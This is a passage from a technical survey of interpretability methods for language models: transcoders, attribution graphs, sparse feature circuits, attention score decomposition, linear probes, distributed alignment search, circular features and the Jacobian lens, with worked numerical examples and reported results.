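Training again combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Each feature works like a replacement neuron that reads one direction and writes another, but there are many more features than neurons, and few are active at once. The direct connection between two features at the same token position in successive layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's write direction and the later feature's read direction. The connection between two SAE features on either side of an MLP runs through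 the original neurons and changes with the input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this design to the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

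JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, computed from features in that layer and all earlier ones.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the pathways considerably. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. The shorter pathway is easier to read but may leave out a real step. In the per-layer version, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer version misses this interaction if it also occurs in the original model.

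A crosscoder also covers several layers, but it reconstructs their activations instead of approximating their MLPs. Lindsey's group used one in 2024 to learn features across an 18-layer model.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined SAEs with the methods for scoring nodes and edges. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They then split each activation vector exactly into features and an error:

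$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x).$$

Both the features and the errors became nodes, so the model's output did not change. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues estimated each node's patching effect with Integrated Gradients, kept the nodes with effects above a threshold, and scored the edges between them in a similar way. They tested the circuits on the four subject-verb agreement templates that Arora and colleagues later used for neurons.

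Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes removed the model's ability to choose the verb, but it took hundreds of neurons to produce the same effect. Hired raters also found features significantly more interpretable than neurons. However, the "neurons" in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream and of block outputs, a choice that Arora and colleagues later criticised.

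The comparison was also uneven because an error node counts as a single node, even though it is a whole vector containing whatever the SAE missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell sharply.

Their most readable circuit was much less complete. To study subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained and examined them by hand. Some features detected the number of the main subject and directly promoted matching verb forms. Others detected the end of the relative clause and moved the subject's number to that position. The algorithm is plausible, but the circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

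### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model reached one output on one prompt, whereas sparse feature circuits describe a behaviour averaged over many sentences. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. They tested this replacement model on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had ten million features, the two models' top predictions matched about half the time.

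Because this is not accurate enough to explain individual outputs, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the missing part of every MLP output as a fixed error term, so the local model reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scales at their original values. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold each feature applies to its own input, and everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear.

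The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token vectors, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the directions that $s$ writes match the direction that $t$ reads. If the features are at different token positions, the calculation also includes the attention heads that carry information between them. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and the match is 0.6, so the edge has a weight of 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to $t$ is 2.0. The graph then explains three quarters of this input in terms of features.

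Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops whenever it reaches one.

To find indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, $s$ supplies 60% of the input to $t$. If $t$ supplies half the input to the output token, the influence of $s$ along this path is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Because the measure uses absolute values, it shows how important a path is but not whether it promotes or suppresses the output.

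The full graph can have millions of edges, so the group keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that come from other nodes in the graph, weighted by influence. It differs from Arora and colleagues' measure of the same name, for which lower values are better.

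A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only paths from the prompt to the output that contain no errors. If a path has three steps and errors supply a quarter of the input at each step, completeness is 0.75 but the replacement score is $0.75^3 = 0.42$. This helps explain why shorter paths score better. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

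Researchers now use these scores to compare transcoder designs. In a test on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a design sharing one budget of active features across all layers scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version with a fixed budget in each layer. However, a high score does not show that an explanation is correct or readable. A graph that included every original MLP neuron would have a replacement score of 1, because it would have no errors.

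The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also compared how perturbations changed activations in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer after the perturbation, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

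### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first.

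The graph contained both routes. On the indirect route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted features for saying "Austin". In parallel, features for the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital, which also promoted "Austin". A more direct connection from "Dallas" to the answer bypassed the "Texas" step. Lindsey and colleagues had grouped related features by hand, so each label covers several features.

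The researchers then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with words that were not names of capitals.

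For a more specific test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. Arora and colleagues later found a similar intermediate step using neurons, so the result does not depend on learned features.

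Scoring each group only by its effect on "Austin" would have shown that "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" all matter, but not that "Dallas" acts partly through "Texas" while "capital" belongs to a separate route. Ameisen and colleagues found another example of parallel routes in the 18-layer model with the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Ablating either the Michael Jordan features or the "sport" features greatly weakened the answer "basketball" but had little effect on the other group.

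Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes, one that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of "36" changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the model lost the correct last digit but kept the tens. Suppressing the features for the final 9 of "59" instead changed the answer to 91, so the new last digit was not easy to predict.

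The graphs can also show when a step happens. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Altering these features at the line break changed the final word, but altering them at other positions had no effect. Averaging the features' activity over the whole line would have hidden this. The group found such planning features in about half the poems it examined.

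The researchers selected all these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those accounts covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features.

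### Errors in the replacement

Transcoders never reproduce a model perfectly, and an important step may lie in the part they miss. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words represented reconstruction error, so Ameisen and colleagues could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but not what had activated them. People trying to evade a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so the method may fail on some of the cases that matter most for safety.

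Defenders of the method reply that error nodes at least make the gaps visible, and that larger transcoders leave smaller gaps. Both points hold for reconstruction error, but a transcoder can reconstruct every activation and still compute it differently from the original model, so better reconstruction does not necessarily make a graph more faithful to the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting how perturbations spread through the model.

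The intervention tests don't fully settle this either. The group usually holds the altered features fixed over a range of layers, so effects on other features within that range must agree with the graph's direct connections. It also keeps attention patterns fixed and often chooses the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

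### Features at the wrong level

The learned dictionary may also divide concepts differently than a researcher would. In feature splitting, a general concept breaks into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature for saying "during". No feature was active on all 12, and larger transcoders had more specific features.

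In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases that fit its description, and a more specific feature is active instead. A dictionary might contain a feature for New York, one for Los Angeles and one for American cities that is inactive for both. Anyone who read the general feature's label would assume that it was active for New York too. Training for sparsity encourages absorption because using only the specific feature leaves fewer features active than using both.

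Researchers usually deal with feature splitting by manually grouping related features, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "Texas". Grouping makes the graph readable, but someone else might group the features differently, and different members of a group may be active on another prompt. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer type, learn features at several levels of generality, which may help.

Feature splitting also weakens a common argument against analyzing neurons, which is that each concept is distributed across many of them. If a concept such as "wrong" corresponds to dozens of narrow learned features, it is still distributed, even if each feature is easier to name than a neuron.

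### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out a larger part of the computation. A graph with frozen attention can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention head attended to the first word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally", but did not show that the model chose that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model copied "B" from the option labelled B, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

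Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by decomposing the attention scores. A head's score for attending from a query position $q$ to a key position $k$ is, before the softmax that turns scores into weights,

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

If $x_q$ is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, and $x_k$ is a sum with strengths $g_j$ and the same dictionary of directions, the score becomes

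$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term in the sum shows how much a pair of features attracts or repels attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head, so they could examine the heads that mattered.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B, and more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Weakening these features at B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing these features from the heads' input at "Sally" made the model predict common names for aunts instead. The group needed to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They needed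 fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

The method leaves some of the attention unexplained. A head divides its attention among positions, so it may attend to one word because its scores for the others are low. The decomposition also covers those scores, but researchers have to look through them by hand. Kamath and colleagues also used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because errors built up when each layer's computation was replaced. With SAEs, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

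Several groups have tried other solutions. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research journal, Anthropic researchers described multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The research group OpenMOSS has built what it calls complete replacement models, which add sparse attention features to the usual transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, which offers these graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B, users can see which pairs of features cause an attention feature to attend to a given word.

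*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares contrasting sets of examples, rather than using SAEs, to find small subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match, including subspaces for semantic categories. The method needs no training, but someone has to choose the contrast in advance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself. After further training made GPT-2's attention sparser, its attribution graphs needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution.

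Frozen attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, treats attention patterns as constants and describes explaining them as a separate, harder problem.

### Random directions and rediscovered neurons

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score on those evaluations does not show that an SAE has found directions the model uses.

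One reply is that a feature can be useful even if its direction doesn't exactly match one the model uses, because it may still be active on the right texts and changing it may still change the right behaviour. That would be enough for some applications, but interpreting an attribution graph requires a stronger claim, because the graph's edges depend on the exact directions that features read and write. A fair test would be to repeat experiments such as the swap from Texas to California with a dictionary of nearly random directions.

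*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features closely matched single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and counted a feature as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

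The other features were much less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, roughly 9,800 features reappeared, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. The features that did not match neurons also moved less from their random starting values and were worse at reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

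These results make the choice between neurons and learned features less clear-cut. In late layers, a transcoder may be useful partly because it picks out the strongest activations of existing neurons. A neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at neurons' strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but a neuron's meaning became more mixed over a wider range of its activations.

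Ameisen and colleagues found thresholded neurons clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result on one Gemma model, then added a trained linear map after the selected neurons. With this map, the neurons predicted the original model's output better than the transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

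Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each most. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. A feature that differs from every neuron can still correspond to something real in the input, but its instability makes it harder to claim that it is one of the model's own units.

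### Results on practical tasks

If learned features capture what a model represents, they should help detect it. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found SAE features no better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison, sparse neurons did at least as well as transcoders in all eight cases.

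This is a serious result for anyone who wants to use SAEs as detectors, but the test favours supervised methods because it gives the classifier labelled examples of the property. One of the main reasons for using an SAE is to find properties nobody thought to label. Marks and colleagues tested this use with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those related to gender.

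| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The groups in the last column combine profession with gender, such as male nurses. A comparison method that removed neurons instead of features reached only 41.5% on the worst group. Removing features gave a large gain, and the person doing it needed no examples of male nurses or female professors. However, the experiment used one small model and a bias that is easy to recognise once a feature for it appears.

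Learned features therefore seem most useful for forming hypotheses about which properties a model uses. Once a researcher knows which property to look for and has labelled examples, a simple classifier may detect it just as well.

### Features that are absent and paths that change

Even a graph without errors would show only the features that were active, but a model can give an answer because a feature was suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. This happens with a prompt about Michael Jordan, but not with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". To explain why the model answered the question about Jordan, a researcher needs to know about the suppressed features, which do not appear in that prompt's graph. The group found them by comparing the two prompts, but had to suspect what was missing to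 do so.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a pathway found in it may not operate on another. Transcoders may avoid this problem, because the direct connection between two features at the same position does not depend on the prompt. But many of these connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The remaining connections were easier to interpret, but the filter can also remove real suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off will seldom be active at the same time.

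These gaps matter for a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". An attribution graph might trace the answer "wrong" back to features for theft. If the model nearly excused the act, a feature for justified rule-breaking might have been suppressed, and the graph would omit it. Because attention is frozen, the graph also would not show why the model attended more to "Stealing" than to "dying child" at the last word.

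## Directions and subspaces as the units of analysis

A learned feature is one entry in a dictionary of thousands or millions. A researcher who cares about a single property, such as theft, can skip the dictionary and look for the direction in activation space that represents it. This suits a distributed code well because a single direction can capture a whole feature, even one spread evenly over 100 neurons, as in the earlier example. The researcher doesn't have to decide which neurons are relevant, but at first learns nothing about how each one contributes.

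### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The simplest method averages the activations over two sets of sentences and subtracts:

$$d = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{theft}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{purchase}).$$

This difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the sets. If the theft sentences are also sadder, part of $d$ represents sadness.

A linear probe instead learns weights $w$ and a bias $b$ that classify individual sentences as accurately as possible:

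$$P(\text{theft} \mid h) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b).$$

The difference of means and the weights of the best probe can point in quite different directions. Suppose neuron 1 has the activation $y + n$ and neuron 2 has the activation $n$, where $y$ is 1 for theft and −1 for purchase, and $n$ depends only on the length of the sentence. If the theft and purchase sentences have the same average length, the difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes the effect of length and leaves exactly $y$. The probe gives neuron 2 as much weight as neuron 1 even though neuron 2 responds only to length, so probe weights are a poor guide to which neurons carry a feature.

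To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers steer along it or remove it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d, \qquad h \leftarrow h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. In the example, subtracting (2, 0) from the activations for a theft gives exactly those for a purchase in a sentence of the same length. Subtracting (1, −1) also changes the probe's reading from 1 to −1, but it raises the length signal from $n$ to $n + 1$. Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared such directions for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. Difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other probes, and their directions had more effect on the models' outputs.

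A successful probe supports only a weak claim on the scale that Shi and colleagues use. Successful steering supports the limited causal claim that moving the activations in this way changes the output. If $\alpha$ is large, the activations may end up far from any that real text produces, and the model may respond through a mechanism it does not normally use.

### Matching a subspace to a variable

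A researcher with an exact hypothesis about the model's algorithm can run a stricter test. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues (2021) proposed that a network implements an algorithm if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. They matched variables to parts along the network's own axes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024), Geiger's group allowed the "part" to be any subspace and introduced distributed alignment search to find it. The search has these steps:

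1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables, for instance a variable $T$ for whether the sentence describes a theft.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$, and start with a random rotation $R$ of the activation space.
3. Run the network on a base sentence and a source sentence. Rotate both activation vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
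4. Complete the base run with the altered vector. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when $T$ has its value from the source and everything else comes from the base.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent until the two agree on as many pairs as possible, without changing the network's own weights.
6. Test the final rotation on new pairs.

If $R_k$ contains the first $k$ rows of $R$, the altered vector is

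$$h^* = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

A hypothetical network with two neurons that detects whether a sentence describes a theft shows why the rotation matters. Let $T$ be 1 for theft and −1 for purchase, and let $M$ be 1 for medicine and −1 for bread. The neurons have activations $n_1 = T + M$ and $n_2 = T - M$, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum is above zero. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the axes $a = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (n_1 - n_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

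| Sentence | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing medicine | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Stealing bread | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Buying medicine | 0 | −2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Buying bread | −2 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Axis $a$ separates theft from purchase perfectly, but neither neuron does so alone. Neuron 1 is at zero for both stealing bread and buying medicine, and neuron 2 is at zero for both stealing medicine and buying bread.

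If the base is stealing bread and the source is buying medicine, neuron 1 has the same activation in both, so swapping it changes nothing and the network still answers "yes". Swapping axis $a$ gives $a = -1.41$ and $b = -1.41$, which rotates back to $n_1 = -2$ and $n_2 = 0$. These are the activations for buying bread, so the network answers "no" and keeps the information about bread. Eight pairs of base and source differ in $T$. Swapping axis $a$ produces the right answer on all eight, while swapping either neuron does so on four, which is no better than guessing.

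In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits. They found subspaces that matched two yes-or-no variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A single direction can represent more or less of something, but some properties are cyclical. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a unit circle and each day is about 51 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the horizontal coordinate alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Steering with a fixed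 vector also would not work for date arithmetic, because going from Monday to Wednesday requires adding (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Thursday to Saturday requires adding (0.68, −1.41). A rotation of about 103 degrees moves every day forward by two.

Any two unrelated features also span a plane, so the definition must exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together. The days of the week are irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

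They searched for such features by grouping similar SAE directions, since an SAE tends to cover a circle with many directions around it. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle and ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility.

To check whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then trained a probe $P$ to place each day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, on a circle:

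$$\min_P \sum \left\| P\,W h - \left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right) \right\|^2,$$

where $W$ keeps the five dimensions along which the activations vary most. They moved the model's point to the position of another day and set everything else in the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector for that token. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

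The plane from the SAE groups transferred between layers better than the trained probe's plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe's plane shifted the logits by 2.58 on average and the SAE plane by 2.01. When the researchers used the same planes at layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect, while the SAE plane still shifted the logits by 2.32. A probe may therefore fit one layer closely without finding the plane that the model uses more generally.

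Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether models have few or their search missed them. Finding a neat circle also doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has one for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

### The Jacobian lens

Probes and alignment searches start from a property that the researcher has already chosen. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary without labelled examples. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

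$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right].$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. They then read an activation with

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right),$$

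where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The row of $W_U J_\ell$ for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the method becomes the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding directly to intermediate layers.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so token directions may be able to rebuild any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that combine only a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The closest point in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations. The J-space has no neurons of its own, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as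 "distributed over otherwise standard neurons", which also carry the rest of the model's information.

Gurnee and colleagues replace one concept with another by exchanging the strengths of two token directions and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction probably did not just contain part of "8".

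These swaps do not show that the J-space matters more than other directions for the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept directions by difference of means, without the lens, and split each one into a J-space component and a remainder. They ran two experiments. In one, the model selected an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions that depended on an unspoken intermediate concept.

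| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept direction's variance in the naming experiment and about 10% to 15% in the other experiment, so a researcher who chose which component to study by variance would have chosen the wrong one.

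The same property can also play an important role outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. In another test, it wrapped lines of text at about the right length even though no character count appeared in the lens, and swapping the counts did not move the line breaks. Removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests. Editing a feature's direction may therefore change only some of the behaviour that depends on the feature.

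### What the averaging favours

The small share of variance is less surprising in light of how the lens works. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength the lens assigns to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three numbers:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. None of the three depends on how much the activations vary along $v$, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain any share of the variance.

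The formula also implies that the lens can miss important features. Suppose a direction pushes the final layer one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the other half. It matters in every context, but its average effect is zero, so $\rho_c = 0$ and the lens gives it no weight. The average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian for any single prompt. If the J-space holds features that many later computations use in the same way, this is partly because the method selects for consistent effects.

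Tests on other models gave mixed results. In the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, *MicroLens* (2026) reports that J-lens swaps succeeded on 73% and 45% of pairs in two fact-lookup tasks, against 2% and 16% for logit-lens swaps. On antonyms, the J-lens swap worked for only one pair in 100. The swap helped only when the lens showed a word at that word's own token, which it usually did not do in the antonym prompts. The logit-lens direction was better for pushing the model towards a particular answer. It succeeded on at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, whereas the J-lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. The best direction for a concept can therefore depend on how the researcher wants to use it.

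In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. His group reproduced the multilingual results but not the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of experimental errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. The evidence for unspoken intermediate steps is therefore stronger in the Claude models than in other models.

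### A direction that works through a dormant route

A direction can pass an interchange test even if the model does not use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a linear network that has three hidden units. On input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

$h_1$ follows the input perfectly but has no effect on the output. The output depends strongly on $h_2$, but that unit is always zero in normal operation. Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output.

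Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on $x' = 5$. The hidden vectors are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, and their difference has the component $(2, 2, 0)$ along this direction. The patched vector is $(3, 2, 1)$, which gives $y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same output as the run on $x' = 5$. The direction leaves out $h_3$, the only unit that normally affects the output, but the patch changes the output by moving part of the change in $h_1$ into the dormant unit $h_2$. If the researcher patches $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full, the vector becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

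Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching a learned direction in one MLP layer changed the model's answer, although patching the whole layer had little effect. They also found a direction that fitted the known circuit of attention heads, so they did not reject subspace patching altogether.

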